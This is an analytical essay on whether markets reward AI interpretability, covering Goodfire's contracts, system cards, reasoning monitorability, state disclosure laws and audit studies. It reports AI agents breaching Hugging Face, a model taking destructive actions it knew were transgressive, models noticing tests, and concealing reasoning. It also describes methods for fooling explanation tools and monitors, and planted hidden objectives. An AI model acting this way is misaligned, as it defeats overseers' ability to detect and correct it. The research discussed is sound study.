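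Goodfire raised $150 million in a third round in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* and SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). By November, OpenAI had explored buying the company for more than $5 billion, four times that valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable another way (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

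These sums show that investors expect interpretability research to become valuable, but not why. Investors would pay as much for a company that expects to sell faithful explanations as for one that expects to sell better-performing models, if they expected equal profits from both. Their money also pays for research that no customer has ordered. Goodfire says it invests in basic research partly out of curiosity about how neural networks work, and partly because it expects breakthroughs to produce better tools.

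### Scientific findings

Goodfire's *Customer Stories* lists two main uses for its platform: designing models and making scientific discoveries. Scientific discovery is closer to selling understanding itself. A model trained on biological data may have picked up patterns that scientists don't know about, and researchers can try to extract them. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had earlier co-written a paper in which researchers did this with the chess program AlphaZero, extracting new concepts and teaching them to a grandmaster.

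One of Goodfire's first partners was the Arc Institute, a research organisation whose Evo 2 model is trained on DNA. Patrick Hsu, an Arc co-founder, said Goodfire's tools had extracted new biological concepts from the model and were speeding up the institute's research. Goodfire also examined a model built by the company Prima Mente and reported finding a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) for detecting Alzheimer's.

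Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, agreed to a similar collaboration with Goodfire in September 2025. Goodfire said at the time that it hoped to find new biomarkers and perhaps make medical models more accurate, but it reported no results. Mayo Clinic disclosed a financial interest in the technology, so it is not simply a customer that evaluated the product and bought it.

In this kind of work, organisations want interpretability even when it does not improve the model. A laboratory that learns of a new biomarker from a model has gained something even if the model's predictions do not change.

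However, unlike most buyers of credence goods, these customers can check what they are buying by testing a proposed biomarker on patients whose diagnosis they already know. A refused loan applicant has no comparable way to test the reasons a bank gives. Biomarker customers also have little reason to insist on a faithful account of the model, because a biomarker's usefulness depends on whether it reliably predicts Alzheimer's, not on whether researchers understood how the model used it.

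### Monitoring and debugging

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, needed to filter personal data out of text before its other systems processed it. Asking a large language model to judge each piece of text is expensive at scale. Goodfire instead used probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the text contained personal data. According to Goodfire, the probes cost 10 to 500 times less than common set-ups that use a language model as judge, at comparable accuracy. A probe scored 96 percent on the task, compared with 51 percent when the researchers asked the same model for its judgement in words.

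Rakuten then deployed the probes in its own systems. A customer can easily verify the saving because it appears on the bill, and Rakuten can check accuracy by comparing the probes' results with a sample that people have labelled. Nobody at Rakuten has to understand how the model represents an address or a telephone number.

A customer paying for detection would presumably choose the method that detects best, even if it is harder to understand. Rakuten's probes read features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into many parts in the hope that each will match a concept people recognise. Goodfire found that these probes did better than the alternatives when trained on artificial examples and then used on real data. But according to the notes to an interview with Goodfire staff on Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, such features sometimes do worse at detection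 than a classifier trained on the raw activity.

Debugging gives developers a stronger reason to want to understand their models. In September 2026, Ai2, a non-profit research institute, described how Goodfire had investigated a fault in Olmo, Ai2's open language model. A training stage that used pairs of responses labelled as better and worse had improved Olmo's general abilities, but it had also made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story.

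Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual pairs of responses in which the one labelled as better had complied with a harmful request and the other had discouraged it. The company could then change those pairs and test whether the model became safer without losing its other gains. The method also predicts, before a full training run, which behaviours the data will strengthen. One prediction concerned fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Training had made Olmo more willing to write these stories, which developers would probably not have thought to test for.

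This suggests a use for interpretability that performance tests miss, since a test can only measure behaviour someone has thought of. But Goodfire used data and models that Ai2 publishes openly, so the case demonstrates a product without showing what a customer would pay for it.

### Fewer hallucinations, step by step

Goodfire's most detailed example of better training concerns hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses and is rewarded for the good ones. This works well for mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers cheaply. Checking every claim in a long biography requires a person or another model with web search, which costs far more.

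Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, looked for a cheaper reward inside the model itself. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fairly small language model from Google, in five steps:

1. Gemma wrote long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and used web search to label each one as supported or not.
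2. The researchers trained two probes to reproduce these labels from Gemma's internal activity. One located the claims in an answer, and the other estimated the probability that each claim was a hallucination.
3. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and then write a suitable response.
4. Two more probes estimated whether the retraction or correction had dealt with the error. The reward was the relevant probe's score multiplied by marks for legibility and staying on topic.
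5. Gemma trained on these rewards for 360 steps. The probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma could not earn a higher reward just by changing its own internal activity.

The full system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. As the table shows, much of that reduction depends on keeping the probes running after training.

| System | Reduction in hallucinations |
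|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Trained model with probes, corrections kept separate from the answer | 31% |
| Original model with probes, corrections inserted into the answer | About 31% |
| Trained model with probes, best of 32 attempted corrections inserted | 58% |

Inserting a correction while the model is still writing helps because later sentences no longer build on the mistake, and the model may also become more careful. This effect accounts for 35 of the 58 percentage points. The corrections and retractions themselves account for another 13, and changes in the trained model for the last 10. With corrections inserted, the probes caught 56 percent of the hallucinations, and 85 percent of the claims they flagged were hallucinations. The model properly handled 58 percent of those caught.

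Prasad and colleagues estimate that calculating the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. Using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before, so it had not simply become less informative. Its score stayed within one point of the original model's on nine of ten standard benchmarks and fell by two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

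The result's main weakness is that Gemini judged both the training examples and the final answers, using much the same procedure. If Gemini consistently labeled some false claims as true, the probes could have learned the same error and the evaluation would have missed it. The researchers also checked labels by hand, which reduces this risk.

A customer could buy this system for its accuracy and lower cost without caring about interpretability. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own account of the work, suggests several reasons why a model might carry a signal about its errors but fail to use it. For example, the model may not detect whether the user wants facts or fiction, or earlier training may have rewarded confidently making things up. The researchers improved the product without settling which explanation was right, and they write that the mechanisms behind the changes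 remain elusive. The company would need a financial reason beyond that improvement to investigate further.

Using interpretability to improve performance might make a model harder to understand. A model rewarded for satisfying a probe may learn to evade the probe and keep the bad behaviour, which would make the probe useless as a monitor. Prasad and colleagues found no sign of this. Their reward probes worked as well on the trained model's internal activity as on the original's. The researchers accept that this could change with more training. If it did, a customer who measured only the hallucination rate might not notice that other aspects of the model had become harder to monitor.

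Guide Labs, another start-up, builds language models that are meant to be interpretable from the start. Its sales could be a clearer test of demand for interpretability than Goodfire's. If customers paid more for such a model than for an ordinary one with the same abilities, they would be paying for something other than performance. But some might be paying for easier control over the model's outputs, which is useful even if nobody understands the model better.

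### OpenAI as a customer

OpenAI's interest in Goodfire is harder to explain by performance alone. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Information reports that OpenAI staff spent the summer trying to understand how the company's AI had caused breaches inside and outside the company, and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in that period.

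Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why a developer might need to look inside its models before they are finished. External evaluators have often tested only the final version, shortly before release. The problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire would work inside the company, alongside the evaluators Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to help with alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire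 will also publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Apollo Research's part of the programme is closer to an outside inspection. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not to suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable.

If Goodfire is working as a contractor, OpenAI is buying interpretability for its own use and avoids some of the obstacles an ordinary customer faces. It has the model, the training data and staff who can test whether an explanation predicts what the model does next. It should therefore be much better able than the public to understand the explanations, although experts disagree about how reliable the methods are.

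OpenAI also bears some of the harm when it fails to understand its models, much as it would under liability. Breaches take up staff time and can damage a developer's reputation, and a breach inside the company exposes its own systems. An agent that breaks into another company's computers may still do very well on the tasks customers pay for. Interpretability that helped prevent such breaches would be worth money to OpenAI even if it did not improve the model's task performance.

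Among Goodfire's known agreements, this is the best evidence that someone with money will seek separable interpretability from a supplier. But it comes from one developer in the months after a serious failure, and developers without such a failure may value the work less. OpenAI would also bear only part of the damage from a breach elsewhere, so some of the benefit of preventing one would go to others.

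Even in this case, OpenAI's goal is probably to control its models. If it found a cheaper way to prevent breaches without understanding the models' internals, it would have less reason to hire Goodfire. OpenAI's customers also gain little ability to judge the models for themselves, because most of the findings are meant for its researchers.

### Why else would a developer fund the research?

People who follow AI companies disagree about how far commercial motives explain the companies' interpretability research. A developer might fund the research to improve its products or reduce incidents. It might also do so to train engineers and attract staff, whether or not customers see the results.

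One argument for interpretability research is that it trains staff, who learn how a model behaves and why its training goes wrong, and can apply this knowledge to other projects. The company would then recover part of the cost even if the research never led to a product. However, it could teach engineers the same skills more directly by having them work on products. This benefit may help justify an existing interpretability team, but it seems a weak reason to create one.

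Goodfire's history gives more support to the argument about recruitment. McGrath founded the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, then left to help start Goodfire. The company says its staff believe interpretability is the most important technical problem of their generation, and that some of them gave up companies or academic careers to join. A developer that did no interpretability research would find it hard to hire such people. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that during the talks with Goodfire, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI may therefore have considered the purchase partly to gain Goodfire's staff.

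One reply is that recruitment cannot be the whole explanation, because these researchers want to work on interpretability for its own sake or because they think it will make AI safer. The company's commercial interest in hiring them depends on these non-commercial motives. Employees who care about the results may also push managers to use those results, and may leave if the work is only for show.

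Another reply is that the recruitment motive is real but probably does little for the public. A company needs interesting problems, computing power and probably the freedom to publish to attract researchers, but it can offer all of these without making the models it sells easier to understand. A developer could employ an excellent interpretability team to attract researchers and still release models that neither its customers nor its own engineers can explain.

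A developer might spend the same amount on research whether it wanted safer models or good recruits, so the size of its budget cannot settle the dispute. The two motives would lead to different decisions when the research became inconvenient, for example if it revealed a fault that would take months to fix. A developer interested only in recruitment would have no reason to delay a release to fix the fault, unless ignoring it would drive its researchers away.

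## What frontier AI developers disclose about how their models work

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, know more than anyone else about how well people can understand those models. Some publish part of what they know, while others publish very little. If unraveling worked in this market, customers would assume that a silent developer did not understand its models, and that developer would lose business until it disclosed more. Developers' publications since 2023 show little sign of this.

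### Amodei's commercial argument

Amodei argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that interpretability could give a developer an advantage over its competitors, but most of the essay is about safety. Watching a model's behavior is a poor way to find out whether it is deceptive, because a deceptive model may behave well when people are watching. Amodei wanted a test that, like a medical scan, would detect a wide range of faults inside a model. He expected a reliable version within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems by 2027. When he wrote the essay, Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features, or internal patterns that match a concept, in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion.

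Amodei's essay makes the commercial argument in only a few sentences. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to create a "unique advantage", especially in industries where explanations for decisions are valuable, and that competitors who did not want this should invest in interpretability too. Elsewhere he gave two reasons why customers might care. Lenders cannot use an opaque model for mortgage assessments where the law requires them to explain their decisions. Other businesses avoid AI in high-stakes finance and safety-critical work because nobody can set firm limits on a model's errors, and a few mistakes could be very harmful.

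Customers can have either reason without valuing understanding for its own sake. In the mortgage case, the lender needs an explanation only to satisfy the law, whether or not the explanation is faithful. In the other case, the customer wants to avoid bad errors, which is part of task performance.

Amodei also proposed that governments require developers to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and outsiders could see which ones were behaving more responsibly. He thought it was too early to require the tests themselves, because the methods were so undeveloped that it was unclear what a law should specify.

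The proposal is in tension with the commercial argument, because if customers reward interpretability, unraveling should make a disclosure law unnecessary. One answer is that the law would also serve people who are not customers, such as regulators and researchers. It would also benefit Anthropic, which has invested heavily in interpretability and would look good beside rivals with less to report.

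### Interpretability in system cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing its tests and their results. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview included a section on "white-box" analysis, meaning analysis of the model's internals. The summary *White-Box Interpretability* describes one method, in which researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity about two thirds of the way through a version of the model. This gave them a list of features with labels such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". They then calculated which features the model's output was most sensitive to.

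In June, Anthropic reported that its next model, Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that such analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Behavioural tests alone could not easily have established this awareness, because a model that misunderstands a rule may act the same way as one that knowingly breaks it. The finding also reflected badly on Anthropic's product, so a company that wanted interpretability only for publicity would have had a reason to leave it out. Anthropic reported such analyses again in its November card for Mythos 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by Mowshowitz (2026), has a section on the white-box results.

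OpenAI relied more on what its model did and wrote. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had Astra continue, in a simulation, 54,218 coding tasks that employees had given to earlier models. Another AI system then flagged misbehaviour. According to the card, OpenAI is investigating alternatives to relying on written reasoning, including monitoring internal activity. The accompanying *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the company needed ways to audit alignment beyond reading the model's reasoning. Two months later, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would work on its models.

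| | Anthropic's Claude Mythos cards, 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in tests | Reported | Reported |
| Written reasoning | Reported | Reported, with several measures of readability |
| Internal activity | Analysed to find features behind particular actions | Under investigation as a way to monitor models |
| Example of a finding | Mythos 5 was aware that some of its destructive actions were transgressive | Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, up from 2.8% for its predecessor |

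Outsiders can compare system cards more easily than they can verify the claims in them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, without testing the models. A reviewer would need access to Mythos 5's internal activity to confirm what Anthropic reported about the model's awareness, and Anthropic does not give the public that access.

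Customers would also need to find the relevant pages. The white-box section of the Mythos Preview card starts after page 110. Anthropic published further cards for its Mythos models in June, September and November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. Large customers may pay someone to read these cards, but probably only a small share of buyers can use them to compare suppliers.

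### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose in general. A Stanford-led team picks one flagship model from each company and scores it on 100 indicators, giving a point for each one that the company's disclosures satisfy. The indicators cover the model itself, the data, computing power and other resources used to build it, and its distribution and use. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers published their scoring protocol and data with the first results in 2023, hoping that comparisons would motivate companies to disclose more.

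| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode project, 85 | Adept, 33 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports about themselves. On average, each developer disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators. Asking developers was therefore enough to get some of the information they had not published.

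The improvement did not last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell by 18 points and that companies were most secretive about topics such as training data. The researchers had changed the indicators for the first time and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. But changes in the indicators cannot explain why companies moved in opposite directions. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral's also dropped sharply. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95.

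Stanford University (2025) groups companies in the latest results into three clusters, with average transparency scores of around 75, 35 and 15. This spread is hard to reconcile with unraveling, which predicts that all but the worst companies will disclose. Stanford HAI concludes that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much the company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

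The Index is only an indirect guide to interpretability. It covers subjects such as training data, risk mitigation and economic impact, and a company could publish all of this without anyone being able to explain why its model gave a particular answer. But facts about training data are much easier to disclose than facts about a model's inner workings, so if customers do not push companies to disclose their training data, they are unlikely to be pushing for interpretability.

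### Whether silent developers lose customers

Index scores have no obvious relation to market share. In 2025, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, all far behind IBM, although these three make the leading models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that Anthropic did not submit a report for that edition, so the researchers prepared one themselves. This does not seem to have deterred businesses. A month later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called Anthropic's system the most powerful and popular one for global business.

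Customers may have some influence on what developers disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies selling only to other businesses were considerably more transparent than those selling to consumers or to both. On the resources behind their models, the four business-only companies earned on average about five times as many points as the other nine. Business customers may insist on knowing where training data came from because they fear copyright claims. But four companies are too few to rule out other explanations, such as smaller developers having fewer secrets worth keeping.

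Anthropic publishes findings about its models' internals and sells to many businesses, which is consistent with Amodei's argument. However, its models are also among the most capable available, and customers may choose them only for that reason. A better test would compare the sales of two developers that have equally capable models and similar prices, when only one publishes interpretability findings. It would also help to compare a developer's sales before and after it stopped publishing such findings.

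Customers may not object to a developer's silence about how its models work, since the silence has several possible explanations. The developer may have done no interpretability research, or it may have done some and found either nothing useful or something alarming. Even a customer who suspected an alarming finding might prefer that developer's model if it did the work better.

### Why developers hide written reasoning

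A model's written reasoning is the only account of how it works that customers could read without special tools, but developers often withhold it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original text, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

The concern is that a rival could send a model thousands of difficult questions, save its reasoning and answers, and train another model to reproduce them. The reasoning is more useful for training than the answer alone because it shows each step of the solution. DeepSeek, which lets users see its models' reasoning, demonstrated this method in January 2025 by training several smaller models on text written by its R1 model. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming.

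In the standard theory of unraveling, the best seller discloses first because it has the most to gain. But the developer whose model reasons best also has the most to lose from showing its reasoning, since rivals would learn more by copying it than by copying a weaker model's. Customers therefore cannot treat hidden reasoning as a sign of poor quality.

A summary of a model's reasoning makes copying harder, but it may misreport reasoning that was already unfaithful. Customers may also get no summary at all. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra for OpenAI, up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. The institute warned that if the gaps persisted after release, they could undermine monitoring by anyone who relies on the summaries.

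A developer can instead show the original reasoning to a few outsiders who agree not to train on it. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. It had not been able to see the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model instead. Such access could help a regulator or auditor, but ordinary customers would have to trust the outsiders' reports.

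### The cost of keeping reasoning readable

Developers have had a commercial reason to encourage written reasoning because it improves answers, but that reason may weaken as models learn to solve more problems without it. In a study at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to the design of a model's network have the same effect.

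Both are ordinary ways to improve a model. A developer that wanted to keep its model dependent on written steps might have to give up a better design or make the model write out steps it no longer needs. The extra steps would use more computing power and make customers wait longer. In the model of two AI firms, this delay is the inconvenience ℓ, which every buyer notices even if few recognise the benefit of readable reasoning. Readable reasoning then cannot be fully separated from task performance, which gives developers another reason not to supply it.

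Astra illustrates how quickly the need for written steps can shrink. The UK AI Security Institute tested it on competition mathematics problems without letting it write out any reasoning. Astra could solve about half of the problems at a difficulty level of 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached that success rate at 3.6 minutes. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. When Astra did write out its reasoning, it used a more compressed style than earlier models. The researchers could generally follow it but found more unclear phrases.

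None of this shows how much performance a developer would lose by keeping reasoning readable. Wang and colleagues describe their measures as imperfect proxies, and a model that can do without written steps may still write them when asked. But even if the loss is small now, it will probably grow as methods that make written reasoning unnecessary improve, because a developer that refused to use them would fall further behind.

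### Publishing measures of readability

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues proposed in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers measure how much a model's written reasoning reveals, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. The co-authors included staff from several leading developers, so the proposal had some support inside the industry.

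OpenAI published several such measures for Astra. One is a direct test of whether reasoning is faithful:

1. Researchers change one thing in a task, for example by adding a hint or a patient's opinion to a medical question.
2. They check whether the change affects the model's answers.
3. A second model reads only the written reasoning and judges whether the change influenced the answer.
4. The researchers compare its judgements with what actually happened.

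The score accounts for both missed influences and false alarms. In the test with patients' opinions, the opinions shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification and gave readers no reason to suspect the opinions had mattered. Across all the tests, Astra's reasoning generally revealed less about its behaviour than its predecessor's had.

Another measure is controllability, or how well a model can shape its reasoning on request. For example, researchers told models to avoid certain words in their reasoning or to alternate capital and small letters. A high score is a bad sign because a model that can do this might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 1.7 percent.

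These figures would let a customer compare OpenAI's models, and they are unfavourable to the newest one, Astra. OpenAI released it widely anyway, arguing that it was better aligned than its predecessor. The company also said it would not accept a decline in monitoring beyond some limit unless it had new ways to show that its models were aligned, but it did not specify the limit.

Publishing a score could also give developers a reason to improve the score without improving what it measures. The easiest way to make reasoning look more readable is to reward the model for reasoning that readers like. The model could then learn to write a reassuring account while something else determined its answer. OpenAI says it is fairly confident it did not put significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning, and is looking for training methods that encourage openness without teaching concealment.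 Customers cannot check from the published scores whether it applied such pressure. A rule requiring developers to publish scores would therefore work better if it also required them to disclose whether they had trained on the reasoning.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish what they do, as Amodei recommended. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover the risk that a model the company uses internally will evade oversight.

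Before releasing a new model, these developers must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may leave out trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This makes disclosures somewhat more credible than ordinary advertising, although a prosecutor would find it hard to prove that a developer had misdescribed what happens inside its model.

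New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. Developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has gone further by also requiring independent audits, starting in 2028.

Neither the California law nor the New York law requires developers to report on interpretability. A developer could include interpretability findings in a framework or a risk assessment, and would have good reason to if it relies on them to argue that its model is safe. But it can also comply by describing only behavioural tests. The laws therefore leave out the part of Amodei's proposal that concerned interpretability directly. A state could add it fairly easily by asking each developer whether it examined a model's internals before release, which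 methods it used and whether the results affected its decision. Developers that had done no such work would then have to say so, and customers would no longer have to guess whether a developer that reported nothing had done any.

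## Can experts tell a good interpretation from a bad one?

A state that asked developers what they had learned about their models' internals would need someone who could judge the answers. A certifier, a court or a government department that wanted to buy an interpretable system would also need someone to judge explanations of how a model works. This is difficult even for experts, because usually nobody knows the true cause of a model's output to check an explanation against. Researchers have therefore built tests with known answers, for example by planting a fault in a model and asking other people to find it.

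### Explanations that barely depend on the model

Some tools try to explain an image recognition model's decision with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that supposedly mattered most. If the model labels a photograph "bird", a convincing map outlines the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on the model at all.

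They replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards until the whole network was random. At each step, they compared the new map with the original. Randomizing the weights erased what the network had learned about birds, so a map that explained what it had learned should have changed a great deal.

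They also shuffled the labels on the training pictures, so that each picture's label was unrelated to its content. They trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The gradient and GradCAM methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Two other methods were harder to judge, because their maps changed numerically but a person could still make out the bird. Adebayo and colleagues got similar pictures from an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. An expert who judged the maps by eye could therefore have mistaken an outline of the bird for evidence about the network.

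*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later reported that whether a method passes depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. A regulator that adopted such a check would have to specify the pictures as well as the procedure.

### Explanations that a seller can arrange

Those maps misled people by accident, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a seller could also mislead people on purpose. LIME and SHAP are popular tools for explaining a single decision, such as a refused loan. They alter the details of the case many times, record how the model responds, and fit a simple formula that estimates how much each detail mattered. Many of the altered cases look unlike any real person, so a dishonest seller could build a model that recognizes them and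 responds to them differently than it does to real cases.

Slack and colleagues built their deceptive models in four steps:

1. They made a biased model, f, that decided on race or gender alone.
2. They made an innocent model, ψ, that used only an unrelated feature.
3. They trained a third program to distinguish real cases from altered ones.
4. They combined the three, so that the result was f(x) when case x looked real and ψ(x) when it looked altered.

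Real people got the biased decision, while the explanation tools mostly measured the innocent model.

| | Criminal defendants | US communities | German loan applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 6,172 | 1,994 | 1,000 |
| True basis of the decision | Race | Racial make-up | Gender |
| Cases where LIME's main reason shifted to the innocent feature | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Cases where SHAP's main reason shifted away from the true one | 84% | 100% | 85% |
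| Real decisions that matched the biased model, in the version built to fool LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, in the version built to fool SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

The deception had limits. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an examiner benefits from keeping the choice of tool secret. Both tools still gave race as the main reason when the third program was poor at recognising altered cases. An examiner could also have exposed the bias immediately, without either tool, by comparing the decisions for real people of different races. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack, but a seller who knew about it could look for a way round it.

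A seller can therefore pass a test cheaply by recognising it, without making its model any easier to understand. The third program was a standard classifier that anyone can download, and using one costs far less than researching a large network's internals. Fixed, published tests are the most exposed to this. A language model that detects it is being tested, as OpenAI's Astra sometimes did, may also behave differently even if nobody at the company intended it to.

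### Searching for planted faults

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether auditors can find a fault that was deliberately trained into a language model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams searched the model without knowing its fault, and three found the objective. The teams had several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, so their success does not show how much looking inside the model contributed.

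Human teams can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later exercises used AI investigators, which can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator that held hundreds of parallel conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it, and then used two methods to train the model not to admit to it. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. Each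 investigation ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tools raised this considerably without looking inside the model:

| Extra tool, with a second AI system supplying varied prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model continues a piece of raw text instead of chatting | 58.0% |
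| The model writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| The investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer | 51.6% |

Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped only with some models. For models made with documents and the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly less successful. One tool that altered internal activity to make the models more honest reduced success to 22.3 percent overall. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

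Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. A model had learned to criticise AI regulation when users discussed specific laws, and the investigator found this in only 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator noticed features related to regulation, asked about them, and succeeded in 8. But the best conversational tools succeeded in 15. In another case, a model cheated on programming tests, and the investigator missed the cheating even though the features related to competitive programming. A more capable investigator might have made better use of that clue, so these figures probably understate what the tools can do.

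### How to make a fault easy to find

The success rate also depends on how researchers plant the fault. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to hold false beliefs about baking cakes, favour Italian food or mention submarines when discussing military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Differences in detection should therefore come mainly from how a model acquired its habit.

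One tool they tested, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It revealed the habit 41 percent of the time on average in the directly trained models. The rate fell to 16 percent when the researchers instead passed the habit on by training a new model on an affected model's answers. It was 11 percent when they worked the habit into the original model's normal training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise.

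No training method consistently made the planted habits easiest or hardest to find across habits and models. The tools worked best when the researchers could compare a model with a copy from before the habit was planted, but an auditor of a new frontier model usually has no fault-free copy. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on faults planted in many different ways. Otherwise, an auditing company could advertise a high success rate by choosing faults that are easy to find.

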